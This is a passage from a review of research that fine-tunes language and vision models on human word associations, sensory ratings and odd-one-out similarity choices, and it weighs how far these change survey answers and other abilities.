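The next table gives the average distances over all the questions. The last column is for an untrained model from the same family with about ten times as many parameters.

| Survey answers | Model | Original | Imitation | Ranking | Larger, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Llama | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 | 0.294 |
| US | Qwen | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 | 0.262 |
| China | Llama | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
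| China | Qwen | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 | 0.328 |

Seven of the eight trained versions moved closer to the target country's answers. The exception was the Llama version trained to imitate American associations, which moved further from American answers. The US results were weaker in general. On a second measure, which also accounts for how far apart the options are on a scale such as "never, rarely, frequently, always", all four improvements for China were statistically significant and none of those for the US were. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen so much English that American associations added little, or that the US is too diverse for one set of associations to represent well.

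For Llama, the training method that improved Mandarin associations more moved the survey answers less towards Chinese values. Imitating lists of Mandarin associations more than doubled Llama's Precision@5 and reduced its distance from Chinese values by 0.04. Learning to rank Mandarin associations hardly improved its rankings, yet reduced the distance by 0.13. The team scored the two methods on different word tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives little support to the idea that more human-like associations changed the survey answers.

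A simpler explanation could be that training made Llama's probabilities less extreme. People rarely split 97% to 3% on a question of values, so a model that gives such extreme answers will move closer to almost any population if its probabilities become more even. Liu and colleagues print five questions on which Llama moved towards Chinese answers after imitation training, and on all five it also moved towards American answers. For instance, the probability it gave to believing in heaven fell from 97% to 85%, while 65% of American and 12% of Chinese respondents said they believed in it.

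This can't explain Qwen's changes, because several of its answers reversed. Its stated belief in heaven fell from 71% to 18%, and in life after death from 90% to 36%. But the content of the associations may not have caused these changes. Liu and colleagues point out that Chinese speakers associate "death" with reincarnation and new life. Learning those links should, if anything, have made Qwen more likely to answer that there is life after death. Instead, it became less likely to do so, though this brought it closer to the 12% of Chinese respondents who believe in life after death.

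The team also selected the 50 questions on which the two countries differ most, and counted how many of a model's answers were closer to China's. After Mandarin training, the number rose from 13 to 25 for Qwen and from 20 to 24 for Llama. After training on American associations, Llama's answers were closer to the US's than to China's on 36 of the questions, up from 31, but moved further from Americans' answers overall. Qwen's were closer to the US's on 26, down from 30, but moved closer to Americans' answers overall. The count alone is weak evidence of how well a model represents Americans, because a model can be closer to one country than to the other and still match both poorly.

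Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained models of the same sizes on associations from four groups: Americans, Britons, people in Australia and New Zealand, and Chinese people. Before training, both models matched American associations best and Chinese ones worst. The team's method, CultureSteer, adds a linear transformation for each group to the hidden state h from which the model predicts its next word:

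h′ = h + ε h W_c

The model learns W_c, a table of weights, from the associations of group c, and ε is set to 0.001 to keep the adjustment small. Switching to another group's table makes the same model answer like that group.

Dai and colleagues scored each model by counting how many of the words people gave as associations were among its ten top-ranked candidates, giving more weight to the common ones. On American associations, training raised Llama's score from 29 to 68 out of 100. A version trained without the group-specific tables reached 64, so nearly all of the gain came from learning the task or associations that the groups share. Without any training, telling Llama that it was a person with an American background raised its score to 49. The tables mattered more for Qwen on Chinese associations, where the score was 17 before training, 34 after training without the tables and 45 after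 training with them.

On the World Values Survey, CultureSteer improved the match in seven of eight cases. The exception was again Llama on American answers, where the score fell from 53.6 to 51.1. Two teams have thus found that training Llama 3.1 8B on American associations can make its survey answers less American, although Liu and colleagues' ranking method improved the match. American associations may add little to what Llama has already learned, in which case the side effects of further training could outweigh the benefit. CultureSteer improved scores on a separate test of everyday cultural knowledge for every group tested, including Americans, so the training may still have taught the model something about American life even where the match on values got worse.

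A model that matches a country's survey answers more closely is better at predicting what people there think, but that doesn't make their opinions a standard of good conduct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on association data may reinforce stereotypes, which the data certainly contain. They suggest using each country's version only in the setting for which it was trained. National averages also hide disagreement within a country. A third of the Chinese respondents chose freedom over equality, so an assistant that assumed every Chinese user preferred equality would be wrong about them. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the survey answers themselves improved cultural alignment but reduced diversity.

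### Learning from one person's answers at a time

In *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the responses of individual participants, with the original instructions. This avoided a problem with pooling everyone's responses into one list, which for "beach" will always start with "sand" even though about half of people answer something else. Two of the researchers also worked on the experiment with US and Mandarin associations, so the two studies are not independent.

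With this change, the model's training error is lowest when its probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer, so an ideal model would answer "sand" only about half the time. The team also adjusted the temperature so that the model's answers varied as much as people's.

De Deyne and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on cues left out of its training data and on newly collected, unpublished responses. They needed new responses because Small World of Words is public, and the original Llama's training data may include part of it. People's most common answer typically ranked first among the fine-tuned model's answers and third among the original's. For individual cues, the fine-tuned model's distribution of answers matched people's almost as closely as two separate samples of people match each other, which is the noise ceiling for this task.

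The trained model also preferred short, frequent and concrete words, as people do. This may be compatible with the finding that imitation-trained models remain too abstract, since a model can come to prefer concrete words and still use fewer of them than people do. The instructions may also explain why the results differ. Liu and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list covering as many contexts and meanings as possible, which invites definitions and near-synonyms, whereas De Deyne and colleagues asked for the first words that come to mind.

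To test the model beyond word association, the team built a network from its answers, as researchers had done with the human data in 2019, and measured how central each word was and how similar each pair was. They used centrality to predict how quickly people recognise a string of letters as a word and how quickly they read it aloud. The trained model's network predicted these times almost as well as the human network and substantially better than the original model's. Its similarity measures were also highly competitive, and often the best, at predicting people's ratings of similarity and relatedness. The abstract reporting these results gives no figures.

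Recognition times are a good test because they aren't opinions about meaning and don't resemble the answers in the training data. But the predictions still depend on the associations. The number of times Germans give a word in response to any cue predicts recognition times well, and a model that reproduces human associations will reproduce those counts. The result therefore shows that the model's associations can substitute for people's, which would be useful for words that no one has collected associations for. It doesn't show that the model has improved at anything other than associating. Asking the trained and original models to rate similarity directly, or comparing what probes recover from their hidden states, would test whether it has.

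### Sensory and motor ratings

Ratings suit a different gap, which is that without fine-tuning, language models, at least older ones, judge sensory and motor properties less well than other properties. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took 3,930 pairs of English and Dutch words with the same meaning and used 60% of the pairs for training. They trained one version on the English Lancaster ratings for all eleven scales, which gave 25,938 questions, such as how strongly people experience an apple by seeing it. They trained another on Dutch ratings of the same concepts, which cover the six senses but not movement.

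The team then asked each version to rate the remaining 1,572 words and used RSA to compare the pattern of similarities among its ratings with the pattern among people's:

| Training | English words, 11 scales | Dutch words, 6 scales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Training in either language greatly improved results in the other. Memorising translations can't explain this, because the team kept the test words out of the training data in both languages. The Dutch-trained model never saw the five motor scales, which must account for some of its shortfall on English words. Even on those scales it improved somewhat, with its RSA score for movement rising from 0.105 to 0.345. People often handle the things they experience by touch, so learning about touch also helps with handling.

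For the single word "shouter", the original model gave fairly flat ratings, while the English-trained version gave clear peaks for hearing and mouth actions, as people did. Wu and colleagues measured the distance d between a model's eleven ratings of a word and people's, and converted it to a score of 1/(1 + d). The average score rose from 0.16 to 0.41. These scores correspond to distances of about 5.3 and 1.4, or typical errors of roughly 1.6 and 0.4 points on each 0-to-5 scale.

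Improvement was uneven across the senses. Correlations with people's ratings exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales, but the correlation for taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56. Most words have almost nothing to do with taste or smell, so nearly all ratings on those scales are below 1, and a model can learn little from them. Rating a random selection of words is therefore inefficient, and a developer would do better to include many food words when asking about taste.

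A third version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. It improved only slightly at rating words. On touch, for example, its correlation with people rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the version trained on English ratings, and on five scales it was no better than the original. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task matters, not just exposure to human judgements. That may be right, but this version also learned from only about 1/32 as many examples as the English one. A fair comparison would give each version the same number. For an assistant, it would be more useful to test whether training on ratings improves answers to questions about the physical world.

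Strong transfer between languages and weak transfer between formats would make sense if the model had mainly learned how to answer rating questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from other tasks, that what looks like transfer between languages may often be a better fit to the test format. The model may have learned what the question means. It can't merely have learned to give lower ratings, because lowering every rating by the same amount would leave the order of the words unchanged, and the correlations depend only on that order. Before training, its ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though a model that can describe an apple must already encode the fact that people see apples. It had apparently misinterpreted the question, and examples could correct that without adding any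 information about apples.

Wu and colleagues favour a deeper change, a "reorganisation" of the model's semantic space. Their evidence is that the model's accuracy on individual words before training was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on them afterwards (a correlation of −0.05). If training had improved all words equally, their ranking by accuracy would have stayed the same. However, they measured only the model's answers, not its hidden states. A model that misread the questions before training and understood them afterwards would also make its errors on different words. Probing the hidden states before and after training would help to distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to those states.

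Results from memory experiments suggest that fine-tuning can do more than show a model what a question means. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026), in *To Words and Beyond*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to predict how well people remember words and sentences. The scores came from experiments in which participants had to notice when an item was repeated. "Does olive oil work for tanning?" scored 0.98 and "We want to make it better" scored 0.56. Before fine-tuning, the models' predictions were essentially unrelated to these scores, and adding three examples to the prompt didn't help. After training on 527 words or 625 sentences, the models explained 53% to 59% of the variance for new words and 45% to 49% for new sentences. Simple predictors such as word frequency and number of meanings explained 28% and 32%.

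People's judgements of how memorable a sentence is correlate at only 0.24 with how well people remember it, so a developer who wanted a model to predict memorability would have to measure behaviour rather than ask for opinions.

Clark and colleagues used the same method to train GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Qwen to predict how long readers' eyes rest on each word. Predictions explained 27% of the variance before training and between 8% and 57% afterwards. GPT-4o mini improved, but Gemma and Qwen got worse. The team also tried a small Llama model but excluded it because it sometimes wrote code or other unusable text instead of a number. Success with one model, like that of Wu and colleagues, therefore does not reliably predict how another will perform.

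### Other explanations for the gains

None of the four main experiments trained a matching model on the same amount of ordinary text. The table shows what they did check.

| Study | Test furthest from the training task | General ability after training | Closest thing to a text control | Size of models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Survey answers on values | No results reported | None | 7 and 8 billion |
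| Dai and colleagues | Survey answers, everyday cultural knowledge | Cultural knowledge only | Same associations without group-specific tables | 7 and 8 billion |
| De Deyne and colleagues | Word recognition and naming times | No results reported | None | 8 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | Ratings in another language | No results reported | Questions about the senses, but far fewer | Undisclosed (GPT-4o mini) |

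The missing text control matters most for values. Training on Mandarin associations also means training on Mandarin, which could by itself make a model draw more on its Chinese training data. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the language of a prompt can significantly steer a model towards a particular country's opinions. Liu and colleagues used Chinese prompts both before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the change, but training may have strengthened its effect. Training another copy on an equal amount of Mandarin news or fiction would show how much of the gain depends on associations. Another copy could be trained on the same lists with each attached to the wrong cue, which would keep the vocabulary and format but remove the human links between cues and responses.

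Associations aren't the only data that can change survey answers. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had language models act out social situations adapted to different cultures, then fine-tuned models on the resulting conversations. This also improved the match with the World Values Survey across several kinds of model, even though the conversations contained no new behavioural data. If such conversations work as well as associations, developers who only want to match a country's survey answers have little reason to collect responses from people.

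In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adjusting all of a model's parameters made it worse at answering general questions. They therefore kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small added correction, as the developers of Centaur had done. This probably limits the damage, but they don't report how the final versions did on general questions. The missing results are a practical worry because more human-like associations in an assistant would not make up for more mistakes about medicine.

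Research on brain recordings has gone further in this respect. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested two groups of otherwise similar models on a wide range of language tasks. One group was trained to keep its match with brain activity and the other to lose it. The models that kept the match did better on most tasks. In another experiment, training a model to match brain activity more closely improved its language skills overall, most clearly in syntax and meaning. Brain recordings are a different kind of data from associations, but the same design would work for associations. It would compare two models with nearly the same training, one human-like and one not, on tests unrelated to the training task.

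The main reason to doubt that these results apply to today's assistants is model size. In the survey experiment, the best small models trained on associations came about as close to people's answers as models ten times their size without that training, and slightly closer for China. Associations might therefore teach a small model something that larger models have already learned from text, as happened with the colours of objects. The leading models of early 2026 also rated sensory properties well without the kind of training that GPT-4o mini received. Larger models still mentioned feelings less often than people do, so associations may help there, but none of the models trained in these four experiments was large enough to test this.

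## Training models on human similarity choices

People give word associations and ratings for one word at a time. In the odd-one-out task they compare three things, so their choices show directly which things they group together. Researchers have trained both vision models and language models that accept images on such choices. The vision studies are useful for questions about language too, because they tested whether human data made a model better at anything else, and did so far more thoroughly than the four experiments on associations and ratings.

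### From choices to 66 dimensions

The raw data are millions of separate choices, such as one person's decision to set aside the canary and keep the banana and the lemon. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, describe the method that turns these choices into a space, called the sparse positive similarity embedding. It gives every object a value x on each dimension f, and defines the similarity of objects i and j as

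s(i, j) = Σ x_if x_jf

where the sum runs over the dimensions. The probability that people keep i and j together, with k as the third object, is

P(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / ( exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k)) )

Here is an example with three invented dimensions:

| | Food | Yellow | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| lemon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| canary | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The similarity of the banana and the lemon is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. The other two pairs share only yellow, so each has a similarity of 1. The probability that people keep the banana and the lemon is therefore 12.2/17.6, or 69%, and each of the other pairs gets 15%.

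The values start out random, and a program adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log P(pair that the person kept) + λ Σ x_if, with every x_if ≥ 0

The first term falls as the predicted probabilities of people's actual choices rise. The second penalizes every value above zero, so an object gets a positive value on a dimension only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Most values end up at or near zero, which fits the fact that only a few properties matter for any one object. Ruling out negative values makes the dimensions easier to interpret, because they can't cancel each other out.

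People can then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The names include "food-related", "yellow", "disgusting or slimy" and "feminine (stereotypical)", so the space contains people's stereotypes as well as their knowledge of objects.

The number of dimensions, 66, comes from the data. As Hebart and colleagues added more choices, the number of dimensions that reappeared in repeated runs levelled off in the high sixties. The number also depends slightly on the algorithm, since *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports 68 dimensions from the same choices with a related method.

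### Finding the dimension behind a choice

To find the dimension that matters most for a particular choice, researchers remove one dimension at a time from all three objects and recompute the probability of that choice. The driving dimension is the one whose removal changes the probability most. In the example, removing food leaves all three pairs with a similarity of 1, and the probability of keeping the banana and the lemon drops from 69% to 33%. Removing yellow changes nothing because it adds the same amount to every pair.

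Removing the animal dimension changes nothing either, because only the canary has a value on it and that value is always multiplied by zero. In this model, then, people reject the canary only because the banana and the lemon share something it lacks, never because it is an animal. If the lemon were replaced by a hammer with a value of zero on all three dimensions, people would keep the banana and the canary 58% of the time, and the driving dimension would be yellow.

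*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* applied this method to ten million triplets, both for people and for VGG-16, an older image classifier. People's choices depended mostly on what things are, such as food or animals, while the network's depended more on how things look. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions. The network also had a dimension resembling the human one for animals, but cages and mesh scored highly on it, presumably because photographs of animals often include them. A model can therefore match many human choices and still misjudge an image of an empty cage.

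### Training on choices with written reasons

E and colleagues tried to teach models the reason for a choice as well as the choice. They trained three versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts text and images, in four steps:

1. For each of 80,000 odd-one-out choices, they computed the driving dimension.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a short analysis of the three objects in terms of that dimension.
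3. A closing sentence named the object that the person had picked.
4. Qwen3-VL saw the three photographs and learned to produce the whole text, first the analysis and then the answer.

They mixed in about 229,000 general examples, such as captions and spot-the-difference questions, to preserve the models' other skills. The test used 453,642 triplets left out of training. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each model matched. Chance is 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 68.7%.

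| | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 41.5 | 40.5 | 37.1 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 53.4 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| Trained on choices with reasons | 56.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |

Most of the improvement over direct answers comes from asking the models to reason step by step, which adds between 12 and 18 percentage points without any training. Training then adds 3.4 points for the smallest model, 4.7 for the middle one and only 0.8 for the largest. For comparison, the 66-dimensional description used to produce the reasons predicts 64% of human choices, and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, matched 52%.

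E and colleagues explain the shrinking gain in two ways. Larger models start closer to people because they have already developed human-like object concepts, as Du and colleagues found in 2025. The training data also give only one dimension per choice and cover 2% of the available choices, which may limit how far any model can improve. All three models did end up within a point of each other, but Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with 7 billion parameters, went from 56.6% to 59.3% on a sixth of the same test, so 57% is not a fixed limit. The largest Qwen3-VL also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it is a poor guide to what happens in a truly large model.

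Putting the dimensions in the prompt lowered the untrained 4B model's score from 53.4% to 49.0% when it had to reason about the driving dimension, and to 52.7% when it could choose from the full list of 66. The drop may have little to do with the dimensions themselves. E and colleagues found that the model sometimes listed irrelevant properties (a rabbit is not metallic, not a tool, not circular) until it ran out of space to answer. A more capable model might use the same information well.

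### Flaws in the written reasons

The method for finding the driving dimension measures the size of the change in probability but ignores its direction. Suppose someone had set aside the lemon and kept the banana with the canary. Removing food would raise the probability of that choice from 15% to 33%, a larger change than removing any other dimension would cause, so food would count as the driving dimension even though it makes that choice less likely. The model that writes the analysis also receives no information about which object the person picked.

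Training examples can contain reasoning that doesn't support their answer. In one published example, the items are a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, and the dimension is food. The analysis describes bacon as food and the other two as having little to do with food, but it gives the corset as the odd one out when that reasoning supports the bacon. Whoever chose the corset may well have grouped the bacon with the piggy bank because both relate to pigs.

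Such cases are common. E and colleagues had another model, Kimi K3, grade a sample of the analyses. It rated 93% as based on the assigned dimension, but only 73% as factually correct and 70% as logically supporting the answer. It rated the link between the dimension and the objects as at least somewhat forced in 45%. Analyses written by a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got similar grades and led to almost the same accuracy, 56.5%.

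E and colleagues argue that flawed reasons still help because each is tied to a real human choice and a dimension derived from human data. That may be true of accuracy, but they also value the reasons because people could use them to audit the model's decisions, and examples like the corset teach the model that its stated reason need not lead to its answer. The reasons also weren't given by participants. They come from a statistical model of thousands of people's choices, which can't show why one person picked the corset.

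### What the control experiments show

To test whether the reasons matter, E and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on choices alone. It scored 56.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 56.6% and well below the 59.3% of the version trained with reasons. The model may still have learned a good deal from the choices, because the untrained model's score comes from reasoning step by step, and training on bare choices encourages a model to answer at once. If the choice-only version did so, the fair comparison is with the untrained model answering directly. E and colleagues give no figure for this, but the Qwen3-VL models lose 12 to 18 points when they answer directly.

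Two further controls used the 4B version of Qwen3-VL. Training it on general step-by-step reasoning, without the dimensions, lowered its score from 53.4% to 47.6%. Training it on only the dimension's name lowered the score to 42.8%. Written analyses based on the dimensions therefore work better than either alternative. An experiment with dimensions assigned at random would show whether it matters that they come from people, but E and colleagues do not report one.

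They also don't report results for a model trained only on the general examples, so the changes in other abilities are hard to interpret. MMMU contains university-level questions about images from many subjects, and MMBench covers a broad range of visual skills.

| | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.4 → 51.6 | 50.7 → 54.2 | 53.2 → 57.6 |
| MMBench | 83.0 → 81.4 | 83.9 → 83.9 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

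The general examples made up three quarters of the training data and included many questions about text in images, so they could account for the gains on MMMU without the odd-one-out choices. A control trained only on these examples would still include some human similarity data, because over 10,000 of them come from DreamSim, a project that collected people's judgements of which images look alike.

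The losses on MMBench were uneven. Scores on spatial relationships fell from 67% to 49% for the smallest model and from 74% to 64% for the largest, while scores on physical properties rose for all three. The odd-one-out instructions were to look only at the object and ignore the background, which might have made the models worse at identifying where things are. These subtests are small, though; the spatial scores are consistent with a set of about 80 questions.

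The evidence from brain recordings is weaker than it looks. E and colleagues used RSA to compare a model's hidden states for a set of photographs with four people's brain responses to the same photographs, one small region at a time. They then mapped how much training had changed the match, but first replaced every negative change with a value close to zero because they considered these changes tiny and due to noise. The maps therefore can't show where training made the match worse, so readers can't use them to check whether the negative changes were negligible.

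### Vision models trained on human similarity

A vision model turns each image into a vector, which other programs use to classify, count or search for things. Researchers can adjust these vectors using people's similarity choices, without any written reasons. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a linear transformation of the vectors, fitted to people's odd-one-out choices, brought the models' similarities closer to people's, while making image classifiers larger did not consistently do so. The transformation also improved agreement with similarity judgements that other researchers had collected in a different task.

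*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) notes that naive transformations to bring models closer to human similarity choices made them worse at other tasks. A later version called gLocal avoided this by changing the overall arrangement of the images while preserving which images are close neighbours. Preserving the neighbours matters because a model needs fine distinctions to tell one breed of dog from another, and human choices about very different objects contain no information about breeds.

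Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, built on this to train whole models. The human choices cover only 1,854 photographs, so they first fitted a teacher, a strong existing vision model, to these choices with a linear transformation. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. The teacher then judged ten million triplets of other photographs, and a range of student models learned from its judgements by minimising

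Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ\*‖²

For each triplet, p is the teacher's probabilities for the three possible pairs, and q is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 69%, 15% and 15%, the student should reproduce all three, not just pick the most likely pair. The second term keeps the student's parameters θ close to their original values θ\* to preserve what the student has already learned.

In one of the original models, a standard classifier, pictures of lizards were close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. After training, the lizard pictures were close to those of other animals. To measure such changes, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people, including choices on triplets of broadly different things. As a control, they also trained students with the original teacher, before its adjustment to human choices. Muttenthaler,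 Greff and colleagues (2024) report the control results in the supplement to the preprint. The table shows the percentage of majority choices that each of three students matched on the triplets of broadly different things.

| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (learned from labelled images) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| SigLIP (learned from images with text) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
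| DINOv2 (learned from images alone) | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

A good teacher helped two of the student models even without human data, but the human choices added another 12 to 19 points. The experiments with associations and ratings lacked this kind of control. The trained students even exceeded the 61.9% agreement between one person and the majority of the others, which is possible because a model that always gives the typical answer agrees with the majority more often than most individuals do.

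The student models also became less certain on triplets that took people longer to judge. On triplets of broadly different things, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose to around 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18. Learning from probabilities instead of single answers avoided the problem seen with Qwen and "sand", where a model gives only the most common answer.

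### Gains and losses on other tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four kinds of student model on ten sets of images, giving each model one labelled example per category. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and image set. The models also performed better when the test images differed systematically from the training images, for instance when they learned "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and were tested on poodles. On a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

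These comparisons test the same student before and after training, so part of each gain may come from learning from a strong teacher rather than from the human choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues have some evidence that the human choices contributed, though they call it suggestive, which seems right. The teacher improved on the test with different dog breeds after training on its own adjusted judgements, and some students outperformed the teacher on one version of the test.

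The training made the SigLIP models slightly worse at recognising blurred or noisy images and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on unusual versions of familiar images and sometimes got worse, though it still improved in most of the tests with few examples. Models that were weaker beforehand generally gained more. Size alone doesn't explain this, because among three classifiers that differed only in size, the largest started worst on the dog-breed type of test and ended up best.

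Training on the human data also helped models match similarity ratings of pictures within a single category when that category was animals or cars, but it made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that this is because the odd-one-out data contain more animals and vehicles.

Which tasks benefit probably depends on what people were comparing. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, note that people judge whether two images look alike partly by the scene's layout, the subject's position and the camera angle. They fine-tuned vision models on such judgements. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, the resulting models were better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and dividing an image into its parts.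 Position matters for most of these tasks. The Qwen3-VL models, which learned to ignore everything but the object, got worse at spatial relationships. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "human similarity" as a single thing that a model can have more or less of.

Human-like similarity might also make a model easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found that those closest to people on broad similarity judgements had the most interpretable features, while performance on standard tasks made no difference. Six models are very few for a correlation, but a much larger comparison found a similar pattern. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities in each of 162 models into 50 dimensions. People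 could interpret nearly all the dimensions that recurred in many models, but only about a fifth of those found in only a few. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. Neither study shows that training a model on human choices makes it more interpretable, since both compare models that differ in many ways.

### Choices that depend on context

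All these methods give each object a fixed vector. The third object can change which pair people keep, but it can't change how similar the banana and the lemon are to each other. Tversky's experiment with Austria suggests that it should. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the similarity of two images i and j vary with a third image c that serves as context:

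s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context image. It stretches some directions of the space and shrinks others.

In one example, people see a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out and groups the two vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the dog and the cart both involve animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dog scores 2 on animal and 0 on vehicle, the cart 1 and 1.5, and the canoe 0 and 2. The cart's similarity is then 2 to the dog and 3 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of animal and halves that of vehicle, the similarities become 4 and 1.5, and the canoe is the odd one out.

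Taking context into account improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%. It helped all three types of vision model that Born and colleagues tried, including the versions that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human similarity judgements. A fixed similarity space therefore misses some of the effect of context on people's choices, even when it matches people well on average.

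The size of the gain is partly due to the task, however. Participants saw the context image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then combined those two with a rejected image to make a triplet, so the participants never picked an odd one out themselves. Because they had compared every image with the context image, a model that couldn't see it lacked information they had used. A simple rule that rejects whichever image is least like the context image would use the same information without changing any similarities. The experiment also didn't test whether context-dependent similarity helps with other tasks, as human similarity in general seems to.

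### From images to language

Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a problem similar to one in vision models. Training an image classifier to tell dog breeds apart does little to teach it that dogs are more like fish than like cars. They argue that a language model learns mainly to choose among words that are likely to come next, so it may not learn how these relate to words that are unlikely there. Training on human similarity judgements could then improve how the model organises meanings overall, as it did with images.

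The main objection is that language models already predict human similarity choices much better than the image classifier did before training. The ViT-B classifier initially matched 35% of people's original odd-one-out choices, barely above chance, while the hidden states of Llama 3 70B, which was trained without images, predicted 52%. General-purpose models that accept images have also been getting closer to human judgements. On the triplets of broadly different things, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 55% of majority choices and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 61%, close to the agreement among people. Both Gemini models are now old, and the gains from human data have tended to shrink as models improve.

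Similarity also affects behaviour less directly in language models than in image classifiers. When a program classifies images by their vectors, moving the lizard vectors closer to those of other animals immediately changes the labels it gives lizards, but a language model can have human-like information in its hidden states that rarely affects what it writes. The Qwen3-VL experiment trained the model's answers instead, and most of the gain over direct answers came from letting the model reason.

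Some of the methods should transfer more easily than the results. A teacher model could extend a small set of human judgements about words to a much larger vocabulary, if researchers check its judgements against human answers where they have them. Matching the full spread of people's answers would suit word meaning at least as well as pictures, since people disagree about words too. The penalty for moving too far from the original model addresses the loss of general ability that worried the teams training on associations.

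The data are a harder limit, because nearly all the choices concern photographs of objects, and abstract things such as consent or a broken promise can't be photographed. E and colleagues suggest collecting odd-one-out choices about social and moral situations, which would need no change to their method. They expect people and cultures to disagree more about these situations than about objects such as fruit, so researchers would also have to test whether one set of dimensions fits everyone.
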